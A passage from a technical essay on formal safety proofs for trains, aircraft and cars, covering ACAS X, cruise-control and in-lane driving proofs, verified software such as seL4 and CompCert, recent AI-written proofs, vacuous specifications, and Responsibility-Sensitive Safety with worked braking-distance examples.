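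One such case is simple enough to check by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s. An intruder 600 ft above it is descending at 25 ft/s, and the two are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 200 ft/s. If neither pilot does anything, they reach the same height after about ten seconds and are more than 400 ft apart vertically by the time they are close horizontally. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at a quarter of g, the aircraft gains only another 68 ft. After 20 seconds the intruder is directly overhead, with a vertical gap of about 32 ft. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already working on it.

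The designers regarded many of the other cases as false alarms. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if the danger grows, so the first advice does not have to be enough on its own. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions, in which advice is acceptable if later advice can still prevent a near-collision. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In another 11 to 14 billion combinations, no available advice met the new condition. Some of those may still be safe, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

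This study proved the regions safe and tested the ACAS X table against them at individual points. In flight, ACAS X also interpolates between those points, and the comparison does not cover the values in between. The study therefore did not prove ACAS X safe, although it is sometimes listed among completed proofs. Researchers have since compressed similar tables into neural networks, which require other methods.

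### Cruise control with any number of cars

Cars on a motorway have no control centre to reserve road for them. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) models cars that use sensors and radio messages to coordinate their speeds. A simulation of the same title shows the basic rule that a car slows down when it is not safely behind the one ahead and speeds up as soon as it is. According to the project's page, *Case Study*, the proof shows that any number of cars can drive this way without colliding, even when new cars enter the lane. The page describes the system as "in many ways one of the most complicated cyber-physical systems" ever fully verified.

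A theorem of this kind can cover any number of cars because a car cannot collide with another in its lane without first hitting the car directly ahead or being hit from directly behind. It must also assume that joining cars leave enough room, because no controller could avoid hitting a slow car that cut in one metre ahead.

The calculation used for the train also gives the distance a car must keep to be "safely behind" another. In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s² and stop in 56.25 m, while the rear car can count on only 6 m/s² and needs 75 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 18.75 m, plus an allowance for the time between decisions. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and gets an update every tenth of a second, the allowance is about 4 m and the total gap is about 23 m. If it may have to wait a whole second for an update, the allowance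 is about 41 m and the total gap is about 60 m.

Radio messages sometimes get lost. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, studied how long a proved controller should wait for an update. A longer timeout makes a message more likely to get through but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

Another group's paper, *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, first describes a broad class of safe controllers, then uses KeYmaera to show that a particular design behaves safely as a member of that class. Engineers can reuse the general part when they optimise a new design for fuel economy or comfort.

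### A proof for driving within a lane

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), came closer to a commercial self-driving feature. Selvaraj worked at Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software. Their car drives itself within one lane. Any software may propose an acceleration, and a small safety controller either accepts the proposal or brakes as hard as it can. They proved that the car never exceeds a given speed at or beyond a given critical position, such as a stop line or the rear of the car in front.

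Selvaraj and colleagues proved that five versions of the safety controller are safe. The first two use the train's formula and assume that the car might accelerate as hard as it can until the next decision, so they intervene early. The third instead uses the acceleration that the driving software has requested. They proved that, for all parameter values, the third version never intervenes earlier than the first.

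The obvious formula for the third version contains a mistake. Suppose a car is moving at 1 m/s, 15 cm from a stop line, and the software requests gentle braking at 2 m/s². The car will stop after 25 cm, 10 cm past the line. With a decision every second and full braking of 5 m/s², the formula gives a required distance of only 10 cm, so the safety controller would approve the request. The distance is too short because the formula treats the car as rolling backwards for the second half of the cycle. The proof attempt exposed the error, and the final version treats a car that stops within the cycle as a separate case.

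KeYmaera X would have missed this mistake and accepted the wrong formula if the model had let it check the car only after complete cycles. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) describes two other ways to prove a faulty controller safe. In one, the modelled surroundings adapt to the controller, so that obstacles always move out of the way of a car that never brakes. In the other, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the controller would have to act. Selvaraj and co-workers worked out conditions that rule out both errors, but the examples show that people still need to examine the model behind a completed computer proof.

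The in-lane proof assumes that the car follows acceleration commands exactly and never rolls backwards, which may exclude steep, slippery roads. It also assumes that the critical position is never closer than the car's braking distance, which is false in the earlier example of the child who steps out from behind a van. Another part of the software has to choose the critical position, and Selvaraj notes that the proof assumed without proof that respecting this position prevents a collision.

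Selvaraj and colleagues found the invariants by hand. They spent most of their effort identifying the invariants and the necessary assumptions, often by looking at where a proof attempt had failed.

### Computing reachable sets during the drive

The proofs so far cover every speed and distance in advance, but only for simple manoeuvres. An alternative is to verify each planned manoeuvre just before the car carries it out. Matthias Althoff, now at the Technical University of Munich, and John Dolan of Carnegie Mellon University developed this approach for road vehicles.

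The planner proposes a short manoeuvre followed by a fallback, such as braking to a stop. For each short time interval, the software computes everywhere the car could be, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect control. It does the same for every other road user, given limits on how they can move. If the car's possible positions never overlap anyone else's in the same interval, the plan is safe. The car starts the manoeuvre and verifies the next plan while it drives, with the verified fallback in reserve.

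Suppose the car ahead is 30 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, and could do anything from braking at 8 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s². Its rear bumper will be 41 to 46.5 m from the following car's starting point after one second, and 44 to 66 m from it after two. If the following car is also travelling at 15 m/s, holds that speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 21.6 m. The plan is safe because the following car never reaches any position the car ahead could occupy.

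In this example the range of possible positions grows from 5.5 m to 22 m in one second. At a junction, where people can also turn, the sets soon cover most of the road, so the method uses short plans and keeps renewing them. As with the other proofs, the guarantee holds only while other road users stay within the assumed limits.

Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in 2014 with test drives of an automated car at Carnegie Mellon. Mehdipour and colleagues cite a study that applied a related method to dangerous urban situations recorded in real traffic. Such tests show that a computer can do the calculations for real situations, but a few drives give little evidence of how often the assumptions are wrong.

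Selvaraj and colleagues consider the reachable-set method's heavy computation a notable drawback, although later researchers have reduced it with simpler models and better algorithms. The in-lane proof by Selvaraj and colleagues is finished before the car leaves the factory, and the car has to check only one inequality on the road. The reachable-set method needs a more powerful computer in the car, but it can handle crossing traffic, which the in-lane proof does not cover.

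Both approaches depend on models simple enough to calculate with. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) rates formal methods above simulation and road tests for covering many situations, but below both for realism.

### Detecting that the model no longer applies

A car can check some of a proof's assumptions as it drives. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a proved KeYmaera X model into run-time monitors. One monitor checks that each decision is among those the proof permits. Another compares the car's measured motion with the model's equations. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the monitors are correct, so the car is safe as long as they raise no alarm.

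If a car doing 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², with an allowed error of 0.5 m/s² either way, its speed after a tenth of a second should be between 19.15 and 19.25 m/s. If ice limits its braking to 4 m/s², the sensors measure 19.6 m/s and the monitor raises an alarm.

The alarm may come too late. This car needs 25 m to stop on a dry road. If it starts braking 25 m from an obstacle on an icy road that allows only 4 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, with or without the alarm. Gentle braking earlier in the journey might not have revealed the ice, because a car can brake at 2 m/s² as normal on a road that allows 4 m/s².

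Fulton and Platzer describe a more cautious method that uses several models at once. The car obeys the safety rules of every model that its observations have not yet ruled out. For example, it could keep the distance required on ice until it had evidence of a dry road. This would avoid the late alarm if one of the models was accurate, but the car would often drive more slowly than necessary.

Once no model fits, the proof guarantees nothing further unless the deviation is within known limits. In Fulton and Platzer's experiments, learning software that was rewarded for reducing the mismatch soon brought the system back to states that the model described. They present this as a best effort, not as a proof.

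### What the successful cases have in common

The systems in these proofs have few variables. The train proof uses a position, a speed and a clock, and the ACAS X proof reduces three-dimensional encounters to two dimensions because both aircraft fly straight. Even then, the arithmetic took much of the effort. The physics is also well understood. All the braking and climbing formulas follow from constant acceleration, and engineers can measure how far a real vehicle departs from it.

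In each case, the specification could be written as an inequality between positions or speeds. The ACAS X specification still took two attempts, because the first version did not match what the designers wanted.

The trains and cars also have a safe fallback. The braking proof works because full braking always preserves the invariant and eventually stops the vehicle. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it is harder to guarantee that they will always have a safe option.

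Finally, every proof assumes limits on what others do. The control centre keeps other trains off the track, the intruding aircraft flies straight, and nothing appears within the car's braking distance. This assumption is the hardest to meet on a city street, where a pedestrian can shorten the distance d at any moment. Birman's "smart highway" would provide something like a movement authority, but only on roads closed to people and vehicles that do not take part.

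## Proofs of the software, and what AI-written proofs change

The train and cruise-control proofs are about a design. The computer on a real train runs machine code, which a compiler has translated from a language such as C, and a mistake in the program or the translation can make the train behave differently from the design. Suppose a programmer stores speed in centimetres per second and computes v² in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers only up to 65,535. At 40 m/s, v² should be 16,000,000, but the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 65,536. That is 9,216, the correct value for a train moving at 0.96 m/s. With b = 1 m/s², the program calculates a braking distance of 46 cm instead of 800 m, so the train overruns its authority even though the theorem about the design is still true.

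To rule this out, engineers must also prove that the code does what the design requires. Until recently, such proofs cost so much that few teams completed one.

### seL4 and CompCert

The seL4 microkernel, which Birman named as a possible base for safety-critical programs, is the small core of an operating system. It passes messages between programs and stops them from interfering with one another. Its developers wrote a specification of what each request to the kernel should do. In 2009, they finished proving, with a proof assistant called Isabelle, that the C code never does anything the specification forbids.

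*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and this proof about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) estimates the labour at about 22 person-years, and *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) at around 11. The lower figure excludes general tools that the team had to build first. With those tools already built, the developers expected a similar project to take 8 person-years, twice as long as one without a proof. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports a cost of $350 per line, which comes to about $3 million for the kernel.

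The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does. Its 42,000 lines include about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 to define what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 of proof. Researchers who tested C compilers on random programs found many bugs in ordinary compilers but only a few in CompCert, all outside the proved parts.

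Both teams developed the code and the proof together. A proof needs invariants, and the people writing a program are best placed to know them. They can also change a design that is hard to prove correct. The seL4 developers kept complex jobs such as memory management out of the kernel, and CompCert works in many small steps, each with its own proof. Someone who starts from an old program has to work out what its programmers intended, often with no written record.

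Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature, a new way for programs to reply to messages, re-verifying the kernel took around a person-year. A study of seL4 and other large projects found that proof length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement ten times as long needs a proof about a hundred times as long. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a conclusion from the seL4 project that verifying systems of around 10,000 lines was feasible. A carmaker that updates much larger programs several times a year could not have re-verified them this way.

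### What others found wrong in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate, for instance by keeping copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or caused incorrect results.

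These bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk (study quoted in Faria, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The study's researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, mentions that a specification can be too weak because it doesn't state whether the system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer sends "withdraw £10", gets no answer, and sends the message again. A server that acts on both messages and withdraws £20 could still satisfy the specification.

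The eight months without a protocol bug are good evidence for formal proof, although the 16 bugs are sometimes cited against it. The proofs kept errors out of the parts they covered. In a vehicle, the uncovered parts would include the code that reads the sensors and the code that sends commands to the brakes. A proved braking controller that takes distances in metres will fail if the sensor code supplies them in feet.

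Proving a design and then writing the code by hand leaves even more room for error. Raft, a method for servers to agree on a shared record, has a formal specification, and many companies have written their own implementations. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

### Machine-written proofs

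Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make proofs of software much cheaper. Language models often make things up, which is dangerous in most uses, but a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. People need to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not the model.

Large-scale results arrived within a year. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

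The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzz test is a short program that passes an input to the library and watches for a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the verification project converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove each one for every possible input up to 64 MB. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

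EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 tests, that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is an access to memory that the program should not touch, and an assertion is a check that the programmer wrote into the code.

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and the libraries' authors did not have to rewrite anything in a special language. This removes much of the reason to develop code and proof together, at least for properties of this kind.

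OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) both give the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of the whole seL4 development. Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. The lower figure fits better with another OpenNET figure, about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At that length per program, 239 programs would need about 143 million lines.

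The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look somewhat more impressive than they are. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do.

While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, OpenNET reports. One bug could make libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of its allotted memory (a buffer overflow). Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. In a few cases, Claude also proved more than the absence of crashes. For example, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

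The guarantees have limits. OpenNET lists concurrency (several parts of a program running at once), dynamic linking (loading other code while the program runs) and misbehaving hardware. EconoTimes adds that the guarantees hold for the chosen tests in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. They may therefore not cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call, or versions of the library for other processors, which consist of different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) notes that the x86 processors in most PCs and servers are harder to model than RISC-V, but the project has now produced a proof for an entire x86 Linux program.

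In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond crash-freedom for one important program. A Google team used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state the properties and define what the processor's instructions do. Nobody needs to read the proof, but a mistake in the 26,000 lines could make the result worthless. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own.

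### Proofs that pass and establish little

Crash-freedom is a convenient property because almost the same specification works for every program, whereas most requirements are particular to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses bugs that break a program's own implicit rules and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A train controller that always outputs "accelerate" would be dangerous, but its software could be proved crash-free with a proof like those for the 123 libraries.

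Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example that a reader can check by eye. The task is to return the largest number in a list. The program is in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets the conditions attached to it. The right condition on the result r has two parts:

- r is in the list.
- No number in the list is greater than r.

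Without the first part, 1,000 would be an acceptable answer for the list [5, 3, 7]. Without the second, 3 would be.

Now suppose the author of the specification, human or AI, writes only r ≥ 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this condition, so the verifier accepts it, even though the answer for [5, 3, 7] should be 7. The proof is correct, but it doesn't prove what the user wanted. If the author writes no condition on the result, the verifier still checks things like whether the program finishes, but it accepts any answer.

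To see how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another group's method for generating verified code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 small programming tasks, ten times each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no condition on the result, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the definitions in the specification.

About 93% of the attempts passed the tasks' basic tests, so these figures do not mean that the programs were bad. The method relied on tests for correctness from the start, and its sample prompt contained no condition on the result. The 1.9% also leaves out conditions written directly into the program, some of which may be good. However, the experiment undermines the use of "99.1% verified" as a measure of how many programs were proved correct.

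The researchers' own system rejects any program whose conditions do not refer to the specification. Yet even on two sets of short exercises in the language Rust that have undisputed answers, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty translation into Rust or from errors in the tests. On the larger set, the team also ran other checks, including whether the specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed these checks.

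Contradictory assumptions also make a proof empty, since anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one assumption in a driving model is that pedestrians always first appear at least 20 m away, and another is that a pedestrian has just appeared at 8 m. A prover can then derive both that the car never hits anyone and that it always does. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from mathematics. An AI-written version of a formula from a reference work looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but a reviewer found that two of its assumptions could not both be true. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

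Such checks catch some bad specifications, but no check can compare a specification with what people want unless somebody has already written that down in some form. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that once an AI writes both the contract (the conditions a program must meet) and the code, "nothing checks the contract against the intended behavior." In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this view, but the experiments above support it.

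### What cheap proofs change for vehicles

AI has greatly reduced the effort of proving safety where engineers can prove it. A team that has proved its braking design can now reasonably hope to prove the machine code too, which would expose the 16-bit error described at the start of this section. The team may also be able to produce a new proof after each software update without spending a person-year on it. Birman's view that air traffic control is far too big to prove looks weaker than it did in 2016, at least where size is the only obstacle.

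Vehicle software still poses problems that the 123 libraries did not. A library test reads one input and exits, while a vehicle controller runs for hours, shares its computer with other programs and has to meet deadlines. The train proof fails if a decision takes longer than e seconds, even when the decision is correct. These are engineering problems, and given the progress of the past year, they may well be solved soon.

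Making proofs easier to produce would not remove most of the obstacles in mixed traffic. No prover can show that a car never hits a pedestrian, because at ordinary speeds that is false. A prover can help people find such errors, as it did with the first train model, but people must then decide what to require instead.

AI can also help write specifications and models. The most encouraging example is a project on Python, a programming language with no precise written definition. In practice, its main implementation, CPython, defines how it behaves. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython's functions line by line into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents tested each translation against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. So far, 4,071 functions have passed review by a second agent, and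 the project has produced 418 bug reports.

This worked because CPython has source code to copy and an agent can rerun it on any input. A street has no source code, and its events cannot be rerun with different inputs. A modeller can film thousands of children near parked cars and fit a description to what they did, but cannot find out what one of them would have done if an approaching car had arrived half a second earlier. AI-written proofs make it easier to work out what follows from such a description, but its accuracy still depends on watching people.

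## Proofs about driving rules: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A modeller who cannot predict how other road users will behave can specify how they should behave and prove what follows if they comply. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of driving rules for this purpose. It comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no self-driving car can be guaranteed never to crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot escape a crash if they close in, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying parked. The paper therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

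To define "cause", they used the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case, after the harm has happened. A car needs the answer in advance and in numbers. RSS formalises five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
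4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

For each kind of situation, RSS sets a distance to keep and a "proper response" that a driver must make once the distance is too short. A driver who fails to make that response before a crash is responsible for it.

The rules also have to allow ordinary driving. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a rule that let a car change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

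### The following distance

The first rule requires a following distance that always lets the rear car stop in time. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at B, the maximum rate assumed in RSS, and stops after travelling u²/2B.

The rear car takes r seconds to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking that RSS allows in an emergency. As with the stop-sign car, it needs vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/2b to stop. To avoid a collision, it must travel no further than the original gap plus the front car's stopping distance. The minimum gap is therefore

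d = vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this is negative.

If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with r = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 31 m and reaches 32 m/s before it brakes. It then needs 128 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 m, so the gap must be at least 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that this is enough only because the proof assumes b is less than B. Consider a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry at 15 m/s that brakes at no more than 4 m/s². Even with no reaction time, the car gains 3.1 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry if it starts any closer than that. The formula still gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car stops in less distance than the lorry.

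The rear car in the motorway example needs a gap of about 145.4 m if worn tyres cut its braking from 4 to 3 m/s². If it keeps to 102.75 m and the worst case happens, it hits the stationary front car at 16 m/s (58 km/h). The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car, which can't brake at the assumed 4 m/s².

Assuming stronger braking by the rear car shortens the gap, but the guarantee then covers fewer cars and fewer road surfaces. With the other values unchanged and cars 5 m long, the figures are:

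| Assumed rear braking | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 145.4 m | 4.8 | 720 |
| 4 m/s² | 102.75 m | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 6 m/s² | 60.1 m | 2.0 | 1,660 |
| 8 m/s² | 38.75 m | 1.3 | 2,470 |

Learner drivers in many countries are taught to leave a two-second gap, which matches the third row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that ordinary motorway drivers often keep much less than 45 m at this speed. To fit such traffic, a car with a one-second reaction time would have to count on braking at well over 6 m/s². A faster reaction also shortens the required distance. Hasuo quotes values from another study, with r = 0.3 s and the same a, b and B as in the example, which give 69.9 m.

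For the front car, by contrast, assuming weaker braking shortens the required gap. Lowering B from 8 to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to 84 m, but the theorem then does not rule out a crash if the front car brakes harder than 6 m/s². Setting B to infinity removes this risk by treating the front car as if it could stop instantly. The gap rises to 159 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered incompatible with normal traffic. They argued that regulators should set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

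### From two cars to traffic

The formula covers a single emergency, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used induction over time to cover a whole journey. The argument starts when the gap is long enough, and the cars cannot collide while it stays that way. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has r seconds to react and must then brake at b or more. The formula guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front car before it has either restored the gap or stopped. If it stops, it must wait until the gap is long enough before setting off. In both cases the gap is long enough again, so the argument can repeat for as long as the cars drive.

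A car near several others computes its proper response to each one separately. On a single-lane road, each response sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the proper response to one car is to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the response to another is only to avoid speeding up, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. A safety proof that covers every pair of cars therefore extends to any number of cars.

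This works because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a driver caught between that car and a braking car ahead would have to speed up and slow down at once. Resolving such conflicts would require analyzing all the cars together, both in the proof and on each car's computer.

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The proper response depends on which of the two distances became too short last. Cars travelling side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, the response is to stop the sideways movement. If one car follows another in the same lane and gets too close, the response is to brake.

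At junctions, a car with priority can carry on as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. A green light gives priority, but a driver who sees another car stuck in the junction must still brake if there is room.

From these definitions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules, an outcome they called "utopia". On real roads, some people break the rules. Someone who broke them is supposed to be responsible for each crash when drivers can see each other, but a crash may have no clearly responsible party when they cannot. Suppose car A follows car B at the proper distance, and B swerves at the last moment around a stationary car that A could not see. A has no room to swerve and hits the stationary car. A was entitled to assume that B was keeping its distance from whatever was ahead, while B broke the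 rules but was not in the crash.

### What later researchers proved and corrected

The original proofs were written by hand. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restated the rules for a straight road precisely enough to enter into a theorem prover, and found several problems. For example, under its reading of the rules, a rear car that stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again.

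A more serious problem is that RSS gives a car r seconds to respond to danger but assumes that it knows the other cars' positions and speeds instantly. Roohi and colleagues argued informally that cars using the original distances with delayed observations would crash. If the rear car in the motorway example sees everything half a second late, it may start braking 1.5 s after the danger begins, and it needs about 127 m instead of 102.75 m. Adding the delay to r seems to solve this for one car following another with a constant delay, but Roohi and colleagues did not know how to fix the rules in general.

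They also noted that one of the main claims for RSS is true by definition. A driver who follows the rules is never responsible for a crash, because RSS defines the responsible driver as one who broke them. This would be true even if the rules allowed everything. A proof is needed to show that every crash has at least one responsible party.

Roohi and colleagues made this one of five challenge problems for automatic verification tools. The others are to determine whether following the rules prevents crashes, whether it is possible to follow them at all, and whether both answers still hold when there are small errors. None of the nine tools they examined could express the problems, partly because none could represent delays.

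Strauss and Mitsch (2023) got further in *Slow Down, Move Over* by proving the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts human guidance. Their invariant is that the rear car, braking at b, would always stop at or behind the point where the front car, braking at B, would stop. They also proved that no shorter distance is always safe.

They proved the same two results for cars approaching head-on in one lane, where both must brake. If each car is travelling at 15 m/s and the other values are the same as in the motorway example, each travels 16 m before braking and about 36 m while braking, so the minimum distance is 104.25 m. They then translated controllers into Python code using a method they proved correct, apart from rounding errors.

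Strauss and Mitsch left the rules for sideways motion to future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the lengthways proof does not apply to sideways motion. They also left out tyre friction because it would make the equations of motion much harder to solve. The part of RSS they machine-checked is therefore the part closest to the train and cruise-control proofs. It does not cover lane changes, which cause much of the difficulty on a motorway.

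Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, stresses how many proofs RSS would need. Each rule covers one kind of situation, such as following another car or cutting in, and needs its own proof. A full set for ordinary roads would take enormous effort, but a correct proof stays correct, so researchers can add to the set for decades.

Hasuo and colleagues extended RSS to cover whether the car gets where it needs to go, and called the extension goal-aware RSS. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the logic behind it. Each statement in the logic has the form "if condition A holds at the start of a given manoeuvre, then the car completes the manoeuvre, stays safe throughout, and ends with condition B true". If one manoeuvre ends in a state from which another can safely start, their proofs can be combined into one.

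*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains the method with a car that has to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. The method works backwards from the goal. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 4 s to change lanes. It needs 50 m to stop, so it must reach the shoulder at least 50 m before the stopping place. Each lane change takes 80 m, so it must start the second at least 130 m away and the first at least 210 m away, with a safe gap in the new lane each time. A car that followed only the collision rules might drive safely past its stopping place. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) takes the same approach to intersections.

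*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses the duties in RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, so that a computer can derive their consequences. Albert Rizaldi, Fabian Immler and Matthias Althoff worked from traffic law instead. In 2016, they used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a program that checks whether a car kept a safe distance. In 2017, Rizaldi and a larger group formalised some of Germany's overtaking rules in a similar way. These programs can check whether a car broke the formalised rules during a recorded drive. This is useful after an accident, but it does not prove that the car will obey the rules in future.

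### Manheim's proposal and the objections to it

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, used RSS as his main example in *proveably safe self driving cars*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to show that proofs can be useful for physical systems that operate around people, and did not claim to have solved AI safety in general.

Manheim's plan has three layers. The car's software runs on a kernel that has been proved correct. Engineers prove that, if the sensor data are correct, the car does only what RSS allows. Ordinary reliability engineering supplies failure rates for the sensors and other parts. Together, these would give a limit on the risk that the car causes a crash. Because neural networks do much of the driving in real cars, Manheim suggested using simple code, itself proved correct, to block any command that breaks the rules.

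The post originally said that if everyone else obeyed the law, cars following RSS would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this an obvious falsehood. He wrote that the road might be more slippery than the car's software assumes, or the software might misread the road's layout even though the sensors work. He added that real pedestrians do not follow RSS.

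Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for events such as meteor strikes. He also argued that safety cannot mean that no harm ever happens around a system, because by that standard only an AI powerful enough to control everything would be safe.

Habryka was right about the original sentence, and Manheim was right that "never causes a crash" is the more sensible goal, but the corrected sentence is still too strong. Suppose a car's sensors measure every distance and speed perfectly, but ice limits its braking to 2 m/s² when RSS requires 4. If the car hits the one in front, it is responsible under the rules because it failed to make the proper response, even though no sensor was wrong.

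Manheim replied that slippery roads and weak brakes belong to the reliability layer, where engineers already deal with such problems. This is a good answer for worn brake pads, which fail at a rate engineers can measure, but ice is different because it affects every car on the road at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest using other values on wet or icy roads, but the car then has to know which values apply. If it must allow for braking at 2 m/s² on snow while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² on a cleared road, the gap in the motorway example grows to about 231 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a study of RSS under real conditions, found this conflict between guaranteed safety and normal driving to be a significant challenge.

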